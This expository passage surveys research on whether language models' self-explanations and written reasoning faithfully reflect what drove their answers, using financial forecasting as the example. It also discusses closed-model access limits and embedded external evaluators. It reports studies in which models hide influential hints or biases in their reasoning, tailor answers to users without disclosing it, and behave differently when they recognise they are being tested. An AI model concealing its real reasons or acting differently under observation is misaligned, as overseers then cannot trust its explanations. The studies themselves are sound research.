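Researchers can also ask the model which edit would reverse its answer, then make that edit. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) does this with ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on tasks such as judging sentiment. It also checks that the edit is small, since replacing the whole Norvale headline with news of a bankruptcy would reverse the answer without showing what the original answer depended on. Mayne and others (2025) found that models can't reliably propose minimal edits, because they change too much or too little.

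### Changing a factor the model leaves out

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that models don't mention. They had a language model read 30 loan applications and suggest attributes that might affect a decision. For each attribute, they generated two versions of up to 2,500 invented applications, one with the attribute and one without. They counted an attribute as an unmentioned influence if it significantly changed the approval rate and the tested model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

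Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often than those with a majority religion. Its explanations cited religion in only 12.4% of flipped decisions. In one pair of applications, they treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a reason to reject the first version and as an acceptable risk in the second. Gemma 3 27B approved applications written in a formal tone 4.4 percentage points more often. Across loans, hiring and university admissions, at least one factor influenced each of the seven models without appearing in its explanations.

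The low rate of mentions may make the problem look worse than it is. Suppose that adding a religion to 1,000 applications flips 60 decisions to approval and 23 to rejection, a net effect of 3.7 points. Almost any small edit can change the decision in a borderline case, so 23 flips in each direction may have nothing to do with religion, in which case a faithful explanation of those 46 decisions wouldn't mention religion.

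The test can also miss unfaithful explanations, because it counts an attribute as mentioned even when the explanation denies that it mattered. Grok 4.1 Fast described applicants' demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a detail did affect the decision, the explanation would be false, but the test would not flag it. The test also covers only the attributes that the language model suggests. As a check, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour certain attributes, and the test detected 85% of these biases.

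A fund could run the same test by varying the company's fame or the tone of a press release. Neither is likely to appear in the model's explanation.

### Comparing stated reasons with measurements

Chen and colleagues compared Gemma-2-9B-IT's stated reasons with the topic contributions they had measured inside the model. They showed it the same *Wall Street Journal* articles and asked it to choose the relevant topics from their list of 46, give them weights adding up to 100, and make a forecast. For each of the fourteen economic variables, they averaged each topic's weight over the whole period and correlated these averages, across the 46 topics, with the average size of the measured contributions.

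The two accounts agreed in part. The correlation was statistically significant for ten forecasts but not for state and local government consumption, residential investment, the three-month Treasury bill rate or the AAA bond rate. In the abstract, Chen and colleagues call this a "stark disconnect", which overstates the result. In the body, they describe the agreement as partial and call even that remarkable. With 46 topics, a correlation must reach about 0.29 to be significant at the 5% level, so there could still be weak agreement for the other four forecasts.

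Some of the disagreement may come from the comparison. The scan used a prompt that asked for a single letter. The self-report came from a longer prompt that listed the topics and asked for weights before the forecast, so Gemma may have relied on different topics each time. The internal measure is also an estimate, based on gradients and 5.6% of the features.

Another problem is that contributions can cancel out when averaged, while weights can't. Suppose fixed income adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a rise in the AAA bond rate for one article and subtracts 0.5 for another in the same month. Gemma could correctly give fixed income a weight of 60 both times, but the measured contribution of fixed income for the month would be zero. Chen and colleagues could avoid this by taking the absolute value of each contribution before averaging over articles. Comparing weights and contributions article by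 article would also be a stricter test, since a model could match the long-run averages using only general information about which topics usually matter for bond rates.

Researchers can make a similar comparison without internal access by using a model's choices to estimate how much weight it gives each factor. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to imitate 100 imaginary people, each with random preferences about one kind of choice. For example, one person chose between flats by giving set weights to five attributes, such as ceiling height. The training examples showed the people's choices without stating the weights.

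After this training, the researchers used each model's new choices to estimate its weights, then asked the model to state them. The correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the models scored close to zero on the same questions, so common sense about flats can't explain the result. Further training on accurate reports raised the correlations to about 0.75, even for people whose weights had not appeared in that training. A correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the estimated weights unexplained.

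The same approach would suit earnings forecasts. A researcher could vary momentum, tone and earnings surprise independently, as Khaybullina did, and estimate how much each one changes a closed model's answers. The researcher could also prompt the model to estimate the same effects.

### Does written reasoning reveal what influenced the answer?

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but a separate explanation may still be needed because this reasoning can leave out a factor that decided the answer. Turpin and others showed this in 2023 by adding biasing cues to prompts. For example, they arranged the worked examples so that the right answer was always in the same position. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning gave other reasons for them.

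Later experiments applied the idea to models trained to reason at length. Researchers added a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, kept the cases where the model switched to that answer, and counted how often its reasoning mentioned the hint. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek R1 mentioned the hint in 0% to 59% of switched answers, depending on the type of hint. The range was 0% to 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model. Another 2025 study, by Chen, Benton and others, reported average rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

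*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to twelve open-weight reasoning models and 498 exam questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint, as judged by two methods. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other counted any reasoning that contained certain keywords as acknowledging the hint and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

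| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

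No single percentage describes how faithful a model's reasoning is, partly because the rate depends on what counts as acknowledging a hint. With the professor hint, nearly all the reasoning mentioned the professor, but only about half gave the professor's view as a reason for the answer. Rates also varied between models, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale by Claude's judgment, with no clear relationship to size. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the study by Chen, Benton and others. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possibly an updated model.

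People who see only the final answer learn much less. In a cruder keyword count, hints appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but final answers are often so short that they leave out most of the reasoning. Whatever its cause, the gap matters for closed models because their developers often hide or summarize the reasoning.

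Whether a model's reasoning mentions the information that influenced its answer also depends on where that information appears. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models clues to a user's preferences, such as political views. They put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as retrieved emails. The models, which included the very large DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, often adjusted their answers to suit the user. All 15 were less likely to mention this in their reasoning when the clue came from a tool. The models also mentioned it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as browsing history.

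Many forecasting systems get their news through search tools, so their reasoning might leave out an influential article in the same way. But Gema and colleagues studied preferences rather than evidence, and a model may be more likely to cite a news report than to disclose that it is flattering a user. Telling the models to attribute all relevant information to its source was not a reliable remedy, since it narrowed the gap between tool results and user messages for seven models but widened it for four.

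Some researchers object to treating a model's failure to mention a hint as proof that its reasoning is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which tested small Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, a hint could lead a model to consider an argument that then determines its answer. Reasoning that gave only the argument would be incomplete but still faithful. The paper also points out the opposite error, where a model mentions a hint in a final check although the hint had no influence.

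### Describing another model's forecast

Researchers can instead have a language model explain a forecast from a simpler model, whose workings they can measure. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*. They trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, to predict next month's share returns from 30 characteristics such as momentum and volatility. They used Shapley values to measure how much each characteristic mattered in each month. Language models then described how the importance of the characteristics had changed over six months.

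Kim, Cho and colleagues required every factual claim to cite an item of evidence. They defined evidence faithfulness as the share of claims that cited permitted evidence and matched it exactly. They gave the language model more and more of the analysis ready-made. The results below are for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025.

| Evidence supplied | Evidence faithfulness | Trends correct | Comparisons correct |
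|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly importance figures | 69.6% | 34.0% | 52.5% |
| Also the size and direction of each change | 90.3% | 99.0% | 57.3% |
| Also which characteristics had overtaken others | 99.6% | 93.1% | 100% |

The improvement is large but unsurprising, because by the last row the model could copy facts it previously had to work out. The narratives also barely connected those facts. Claude Opus 5, as judge, gave them about 2 out of 5 for combining evidence into an interpretation.

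Ten people with an interest in investing rated narratives for two cases each. They preferred versions that also described similar past periods, rating them 3.62 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.16 for versions without. But those periods were almost useless for predicting the market. Forecasts of the next month's average return based on them were off by an average of 4.00 percentage points, compared with 4.04 for forecasts based on randomly chosen periods. The preference is uncertain with so few raters, but the result suggests that people may find an explanation more useful even when it isn't more informative.

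The study tests whether a language model accurately reports numbers it has been given, not whether it can explain its own forecasts. An accurate narrative also doesn't improve the underlying forecast. XGBoost's predicted ranking of shares had an average correlation of only 0.036 with the actual ranking.

### What self-explanations are good for

An imperfect explanation can still help someone predict what a model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured this for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model made a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether an employee would leave a company, and explained it. Five other models then predicted its answer to a similar case, with and without the explanation. The score was:

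gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, which counts as a 30% gain. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

Much of that benefit didn't depend on self-knowledge, because explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer were nearly as useful. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. The difference was small but consistent across all five families. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 justified letting a car continue straight ahead on the principle of not intervening, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' sexes.

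This test also has an advantage over tests that use hints, because newer models follow hints less often. A fund could apply it by checking whether a model's explanation of one forecast helps analysts predict the model's forecasts for similar announcements.

Researchers can also use a model's self-explanation to decide what to test, since its list of reasons is easy to get and provides candidates for probes and deletions. Lists from other models can supply some of the factors it leaves out.

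Written reasoning can also contribute to the answer. Young describes experiments by Lanham and others (2023), who cut short the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes into it. The answers changed much more on some tasks than on others. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a version of this test that needs only text. The model rewrites its explanation to support a different answer, then answers the question again with the new explanation in the prompt. If the answer changes, the explanation in the prompt affects the model's answer, but this doesn't prove that the original explanation produced the original answer.

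Finally, experts can check what an explanation claims about the world. An analyst can look up whether a navy contract secures years of revenue. Gemma's account of the 2008 crisis says that demand for Treasury bills pushed up their rates, and any bond trader would notice that this is backwards. The account may still be faithful, because Gemma may have predicted higher rates as a result of that same mistake.

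## What closed models prevent

Chen and colleagues could trace Gemma's mistaken Treasury bill forecast to internal features because Google lets anyone download Gemma's weights. Outsiders can't do this with GPT-6 Astra, which is closed. Closed models also make simpler work harder, such as measuring accuracy or testing inputs. Michaelov and colleagues give three reasons: the company may change or withdraw the model, it combines the model with other software, and it withholds information that researchers need.

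The table shows which claims they think each kind of model can support. The examples are invented.

| Claim | Closed model | Open-weight model | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system can do this | Yes | Yes | Some model beats guessing on headlines from after its cutoff |
| This answer is right, and others can check it | Yes | Yes | A model proposes a trading rule, which researchers then test |
| This model performs at this level | Only if the version stays fixed | Yes | The model is right on 54% of headlines |
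| This model is better than that one | Only if researchers can also separate the model from the rest of the product | Yes | A large model reads earnings news better than a small one |
| This behaviour has this explanation, judging by outputs | Only if the company also supplies the missing information | Yes | The model relies on company names |
| This internal mechanism produces the behaviour | No | Sometimes; may also need training data or code | A feature for falling revenue lowers the score for "good" |

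Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that meets the conditions in the middle rows, so they consider closed models generally unsuitable for those claims. But they define a closed model strictly, as a system that takes in text and returns only text, like ChatGPT in a browser. Programming interfaces often offer more, so whether a company's model is suitable for a particular study depends on what the company provides.

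### When the version changes or disappears

Michaelov and colleagues cite research that compared the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Accuracy at recognizing prime numbers changed by as much as 60%. On a yes-or-no question, a change that large may come from a shift in the model's default answer rather than its ability. In the headline task, an update that made a model more likely to answer "bad" would add short positions to the portfolio, even if its ability to interpret the news had not improved.

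Companies offer named versions to prevent this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes these snapshots as a way to keep performance and behaviour consistent, but the only one it lists for that model has no date in its name. A model can also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that on September 25, 2026, the company fixed a bug that had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding images. Both models kept their names, and OpenAI advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. The change probably didn't affect a study of text headlines, but researchers had to rely on OpenAI to announce it.

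Companies also rarely disclose the hardware they use or how far they compress a model's weights. Khaybullina's results for the smallest Qwen model suggest that compression can matter a great deal, at least for small models.

When a company withdraws a model, most researchers can no longer repeat the research on it. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini on January 14, 2027. The studies of inner confidence, anonymized earnings calls and the altered trolley problem each used one of these models. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but other researchers will have only the published results and any saved outputs. Claude Sonnet 4, which approved more loan applicants with a minority religion, has been unavailable from Anthropic since June 15, 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they are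 studying. The company has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models available again.

Suppose a fund has saved a withdrawn model's answers to 10,000 headlines. It can still compare accuracy across types of news, but it can't delete the company names from the headlines and run the model again. A replacement with the same accuracy may behave differently. Two models that are each right on 54% of headlines could disagree on as many as 92% of them. A fund therefore needs to run any tests that change the headlines before the model is shut down.

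Google creates a different risk because it often redirects requests for retired models to other models, and researchers may not notice the switch. Requests to a retired OpenAI or Anthropic model fail, so the researcher finds out immediately. On September 18, 2026, Google announced that it would keep serving its Gemini 2.5 models until further notice. But since December 1, it has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* from Releasebot, a site that collects companies' announcements. Google will start sending requests for Gemini 4 Argon to Gemini 4 Carbon on December 15, about two months after Argon's general release.

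A researcher's script would keep running after such a switch, so the results would mix two models. The new model probably also has a later training cutoff. Headlines that tested forecasting in November could therefore test memory in December, which alone could raise accuracy.

### When the product does more than run the model

A language model with a calculator does better at arithmetic than the same model without one, so a product's correct sum doesn't show that its language model can add. Michaelov and colleagues use this example to explain what they call the credit assignment problem. Web search can cause a similar problem in the headline task, because the product may look up the share price that followed an old headline.

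Search is legitimate when the product makes its forecast before the event, but it is still unclear how much of the accuracy comes from the model and how much from search. Suppose the product is right on 57% of new headlines with search and 52% without it. The extra five points depend on which articles the product finds and how the model uses them. Researchers can make this comparison through OpenAI's API, because OpenAI's *Create a model response* lists web search as an optional tool.

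Researchers studying closed models can't switch off all the hidden instructions and filters around them. Michaelov and colleagues report that nearly all chat products put hidden instructions before the user's prompt, and that Anthropic is one of the few companies to publish any of them. An instruction to be careful with financial advice could make a model answer "UNKNOWN" more often. A filter that blocked some news about weapons could remove Norvale's navy contract from the study. Either would change the model's measured record even if its weights stayed the same.

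Companies also don't generally disclose how their software chooses each token. One common setting, called temperature, changes the probabilities before the software draws from them:

sampling probability of a token = p^(1/T) ÷ sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens

Sampling at temperature T raises the model's probability for each token to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If the only two answers are "good" at 0.70 and "bad" at 0.30, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares both, so "good" comes up 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%, of the time. A researcher who estimates the probability by repeating the question would get about 0.84, and couldn't recover the 0.70 without knowing the temperature.

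Michaelov and colleagues accept that researchers can evaluate and compare whole products if they can hold the version fixed, but not explain why one does better. This limit matters even to a fund that uses the whole product. If the search tool loses access to an important news site, the fund can't tell from its record how accurate the product will be without it.

### What the interfaces leave out

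Michaelov and colleagues illustrate the information restriction problem with a sentence about a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. A researcher might want to know whether a model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". The model's top answer may be neither word, so the generated text doesn't show which of the two is more probable. Asking the model which word makes more sense is a different task, and earlier research suggests that this method favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models.

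The same loss of information affects news classification. In an example from Google's *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, a classifier assigns log probabilities of −0.0214 to "Neutral", −4.8219 to "Positive" and −5.6293 to "Negative", or about 97.9%, 0.8% and 0.4%. It answers "Neutral", but it rates "Positive" more than twice as likely as "Negative". A researcher could use that small difference to rank neutral headlines, but would rarely see it in the text output.

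Repeating the question could recover the difference between 0.8% and 0.4%, but the difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 2,300 runs. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If each run used 100 input tokens and 200 output tokens, including reasoning, 2,300 runs would cost about $25 per headline, or about $250,000 for 10,000 headlines.

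*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) also proposes repeated sampling for interfaces that don't provide token probabilities, such as Claude's. With 1,000 samples, its tests of whether a given model wrote a text worked almost as well as with exact probabilities in most settings. But those tests combine evidence from every token in a passage, and a one-word forecast provides only one token.

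This table shows what the three companies offered in early December 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Only with reasoning effort at "none", which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow | No | From some models, but not Gemini 3.X |
| Choice of temperature | Only with reasoning effort at "none" | Not in the interface version of October 21, 2026 | Being phased out since July 2026 |
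| Named versions | Yes, though GPT-6 Astra's name has no date | Yes, some with dates in their names | Yes, alongside "latest" names that move to new models |
| Notice before retirement | At least six months for most models, but three for GPT-4o | At least 60 days | Varies; 14 days for Gemini 4 Argon |
| Requests after retirement | Fail | Fail | Often go to another model |

In November 2026, Google also released Gemini Decision 1, which it describes as making calibrated choices between categories (announcement on Releasebot). The model would suit the headline task, but its choices wouldn't explain Gemini 4's forecasts because the two models are separate.

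GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 don't provide embeddings either. The GPT-6 Astra page lists them as unsupported, and Google offers them through a separate model, Gemini Embedding 2. A classifier that uses embeddings from a separate model, as Lopez-Lira and Tang's did, can't show what GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 computes when it processes a headline.

Researchers may also be unable to read a closed model's full reasoning. OpenAI's *Shared*, a reference page for developers, includes an option to generate a summary of a model's reasoning. A summary is weaker evidence than the full text. If it doesn't mention the company's fame, the full reasoning may not mention it either, or the summary may have left it out.

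OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning. It stopped accepting new organizations on May 7, 2026, and on January 6, 2027, it will stop existing customers from starting new jobs. GPT-6 Astra doesn't support fine-tuning. Two ways of studying closed models depended on this service. Pan and colleagues used it to trace answers to examples they had supplied, and Plunkett and colleagues used it to give GPT-4o known preferences and test whether it could report them.

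The missing training data makes it hard to know when a clean test can begin. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a knowledge cutoff of April 30, 2026, but it released the model on September 3. Outsiders can't check whether later stages of training added newer text. Starting the test on May 1 gives about seven months of data by early December, while starting at the release gives three. For modest ratios, a useful approximation is:

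standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio ≈ 1 ÷ √(years of data)

The longer test has a standard error of about 1.3 and the shorter one about 2. With the safer start date, even a ratio of 3 would be weak evidence of skill.

### Why companies restrict access

Michaelov and colleagues give competition as the main reason for the secrecy. Details of a model's design and training could help a rival build a similar one. Token probabilities could help too, because they reveal the model's ranking of the alternatives as well as its answer, so each request gives the rival more to train on. A company's terms may also restrict training another model on its model's answers, and researchers who plan to do this should check them first.

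Security is a stronger argument for withholding weights. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the company's filters or monitoring, and the company can't take them back. But this argument doesn't apply to everything companies withhold; publishing the default temperature, for example, would reveal little about how to build the model.

One reason companies retire old versions is that keeping them running takes up computing capacity. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones, and Google cited capacity when it restricted Gemini 2.5 to existing users. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that companies could let users choose an exact version and promise to keep it available for a reasonable period. This would cost money but wouldn't require revealing trade secrets.

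### Where a closed model is enough

A closed model is enough to show that a task is possible. If a commercial system beats professional forecasters, we know that a system can do so, whatever combination of model, search and instructions produced the result. Showing this takes more evidence in forecasting than in mathematics, where one correct proof is enough, because a single correct forecast may be luck.

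Closed models can also produce answers that people can check independently. A fund could ask GPT-6 Astra for trading rules instead of forecasts. If the model proposed buying shares after purchases by company directors, the fund could test that rule without using the model again. The test would still need data from after the training cutoff, since the model may have proposed the rule because its training data showed that the rule had worked. But the fund would know exactly what the rule depended on, and could keep using it after the model was retired.

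Measuring performance on a fixed version is harder to justify, but I think Michaelov and colleagues are slightly too strict about it. They want assurances about stability and long-term access that no company gives. If a fund uses one named version, turns off search and records each forecast before the outcome, it can learn how well that setup performed during the test. It should rerun the test when the company announces a change, and shouldn't assume that the next version will perform as well.

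Some questions require studying the closed product itself. Michaelov and colleagues accept research on deployed systems when the aim is to learn how those systems affect people. A study of how ChatGPT influences private investors should use the product those investors use, including its hidden instructions and search.

For most other research, they recommend using an open-weight model wherever possible, and argue that a closed model's reported performance isn't a good enough reason to choose it. This advice makes sense for a scientist who wants to know how language models in general process financial news. It is less helpful to a fund that already trades on GPT-6 Astra's forecasts, because an explanation of why Gemma predicts well may not apply to GPT-6 Astra.

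## Working around missing access

A fund that trades on GPT-6 Astra's forecasts can't inspect the model, but it can study an open-weight model instead. It can also read what OpenAI publishes about its models' internals, or rely on outside evaluators to whom the company has given access. Anyone can study an open-weight model, but the resulting explanation applies to GPT-6 Astra only if the two models behave alike.

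### Testing a stand-in

Suppose the fund takes 1,000 headlines and asks both models whether each is good or bad for the share price. The headlines should come from after both training cutoffs, or one model's training data may include outcomes that the other's doesn't. The models give the same answer on 900 headlines, so they agree 90% of the time.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If each model answers "good" 80% of the time and their answers are otherwise unrelated, they will agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of headlines. A common correction, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the remaining gap the models close:

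kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The fund then replaces every company name with "a company" and asks the models again. Agreement falls to 60%. If each model now answers "good" half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.2.

The 60% agreement without company names matters more than the 90% agreement with them, because an explanation implies what would change the answer. If famous companies also tend to have better news, a model that relies on names and a model that relies on events will usually agree on the original headlines, but less often once the names are removed. For agreement to fall from 900 headlines to 600, removing the names must have reversed one model's answer but not the other's on at least 300 headlines, and possibly on as many as 500. An account of how the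 stand-in uses company names would therefore be a poor guide to how GPT-6 Astra uses them.

Before rejecting the stand-in, the fund should run the edited headlines through GPT-6 Astra twice. A model that gives "good" a probability of 0.7 and samples its answers accordingly will give the same answer twice only 58% of the time. If the edits have made every headline that ambiguous, even an exact copy of GPT-6 Astra would match its answers no more often than the stand-in did.

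High agreement on edited headlines can mislead too. If an edit almost never changes GPT-6 Astra's answer, a stand-in that ignores the edit will still seem to match it well. The fund should find the headlines where the edit reverses GPT-6 Astra's answer and count how often it also reverses the stand-in's. It also needs to edit the cue it wants to explain, since a test that changes company names can't support a claim about tone.

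Once the fund has run all these edits, it knows how GPT-6 Astra responds to them and hardly needs the stand-in for those cues. The stand-in is more useful for finding cues that nobody thought to edit. For example, a feature scan of Gemma might show that passing references to lawsuits lower its forecasts. The fund could then delete such references from the headlines it gives GPT-6 Astra and measure the effect. The conclusion would rest on GPT-6 Astra's answers, so it would hold even if Gemma worked quite differently internally.

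### Whether explanations carry over

Evidence is mixed on whether one model's explanation applies to another. In Khaybullina's test, Qwen2.5-1.5B relied mostly on tone and Qwen2.5-7B on the earnings surprise, although both come from the same developer and generation.

Internal components can differ even between models with the same design. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and others compared GPT-2 models trained from different random starting values. Only 1% to 5% of neurons, the individual units in the feed-forward blocks, consistently activated on the same inputs across the models. Features may carry over better than neurons. Lan and others (2024) used sparse autoencoders to match features from different models and found significant similarities in how the features were arranged. But even if two models both have a feature for lawsuits, it can affect their forecasts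 by different amounts.

In their study of Gemma's internals, Chen and colleagues made one comparison with a closed model, GPT-5.5. They found that written instructions to be more risk-averse changed its choices abruptly, as they had Gemma's. That similarity in behaviour doesn't show that GPT-5.5 has a similar caution feature, or that steering such a feature would change its choices smoothly.

It also doesn't show that the jumps have the same cause. When strong instructions made Gemma choose the less valuable of two equally risky projects, activation linked to capital budgeting fell at the same time. If GPT-5.5 made the same mistake, only OpenAI could check for a similar fall. Chen and colleagues found that a steering strength calibrated on one prompt worked on related prompts, but this shows only transfer between prompts within Gemma, not transfer to other models.

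A stand-in should also forecast about as well as the model it replaces. If GPT-6 Astra is right on 54% of headlines and the stand-in on 52%, the two-point difference may be what the fund wants to explain. Open-weight models have come close in general ability. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that DeepSeek's own estimate puts its V4 model three to six months behind the leading models in general performance. The gap in forecasting could be larger or smaller, and the fund could measure it by testing both models on the 1,000 headlines.

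### What developers publish about their own models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hold the weights of their closed models, so they can study these models with probes, patching and feature scans. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. The features missed a good deal of what GPT-4 used. When the researchers replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

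Anthropic researchers extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported that these gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Both models are now well behind current ones, and the best-known examples concern bridges, rhymes and arithmetic rather than share prices.

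Companies also publish a safety report, called a system card, with most new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classifies the model family's capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. Some cards include interpretability work. For the Claude Sonnet 4.5 card in 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal signals linked to the model's recognition that it was being tested, and found that the model misbehaved more often in some cases. That research addresses safety, and a developer has less reason to find out why its model reads earnings news well.

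Outsiders can check only part of what a developer reports. Suppose OpenAI announced that a feature for lawsuits lowers GPT-6 Astra's forecasts. A researcher could remove mentions of lawsuits from some headlines and see whether the forecasts rose, but many other mechanisms would also make them rise. The researcher also couldn't tell whether OpenAI had looked at ten features or ten thousand before choosing that one. Anthropic's open circuit-tracing tools let outsiders test the method on open-weight models, but those tests don't check any particular finding about Claude.

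Having a model's weights doesn't guarantee an explanation either. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI staff scrambled in the summer of 2026 to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. OpenAI's leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, an interpretability startup backed by Anthropic.

### Evaluators inside the companies

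In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began giving selected outsiders much more access than ordinary customers have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, was receiving "employee-like" access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

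OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, announcing agreements with four organizations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

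| Evaluator | Subject | What it may inspect | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Internal tools and information | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require redactions within set categories |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Outputs from intermediate versions of the model, training and test transcripts, monitoring records | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
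| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Selected models and intermediate versions, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems | As above; what staff say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent evidence |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models with their full written reasoning, selected tests, transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |
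| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

Of these assignments, only Goodfire's is described as an analysis of model internals, which would normally include activations. OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task, includes source code and model checkpoints, which are saved versions of the weights (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). But evaluators who can run a checkpoint only through OpenAI's software may see only the text it produces. METR's assignment at OpenAI, for instance, covers sampling outputs from checkpoints. METR's "employee-like" access at Anthropic may or may not allow it to record activations.

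Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work, since OpenAI's researchers are its main audience. OpenAI's earlier interest in buying Goodfire is another reason to be cautious about Goodfire's independence, although Mowshowitz cites a report that Goodfire turned the offer down.

The models' written reasoning may be the most useful thing available to anyone studying explanations. Ordinary customers often get only a summary, but Transluce will have the full text for six weeks from early December. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave similar access earlier, when they supplied their most capable internal models, along with the full reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

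METR's earlier work at Anthropic shows what readers can learn from such access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. Readers can't recalculate the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

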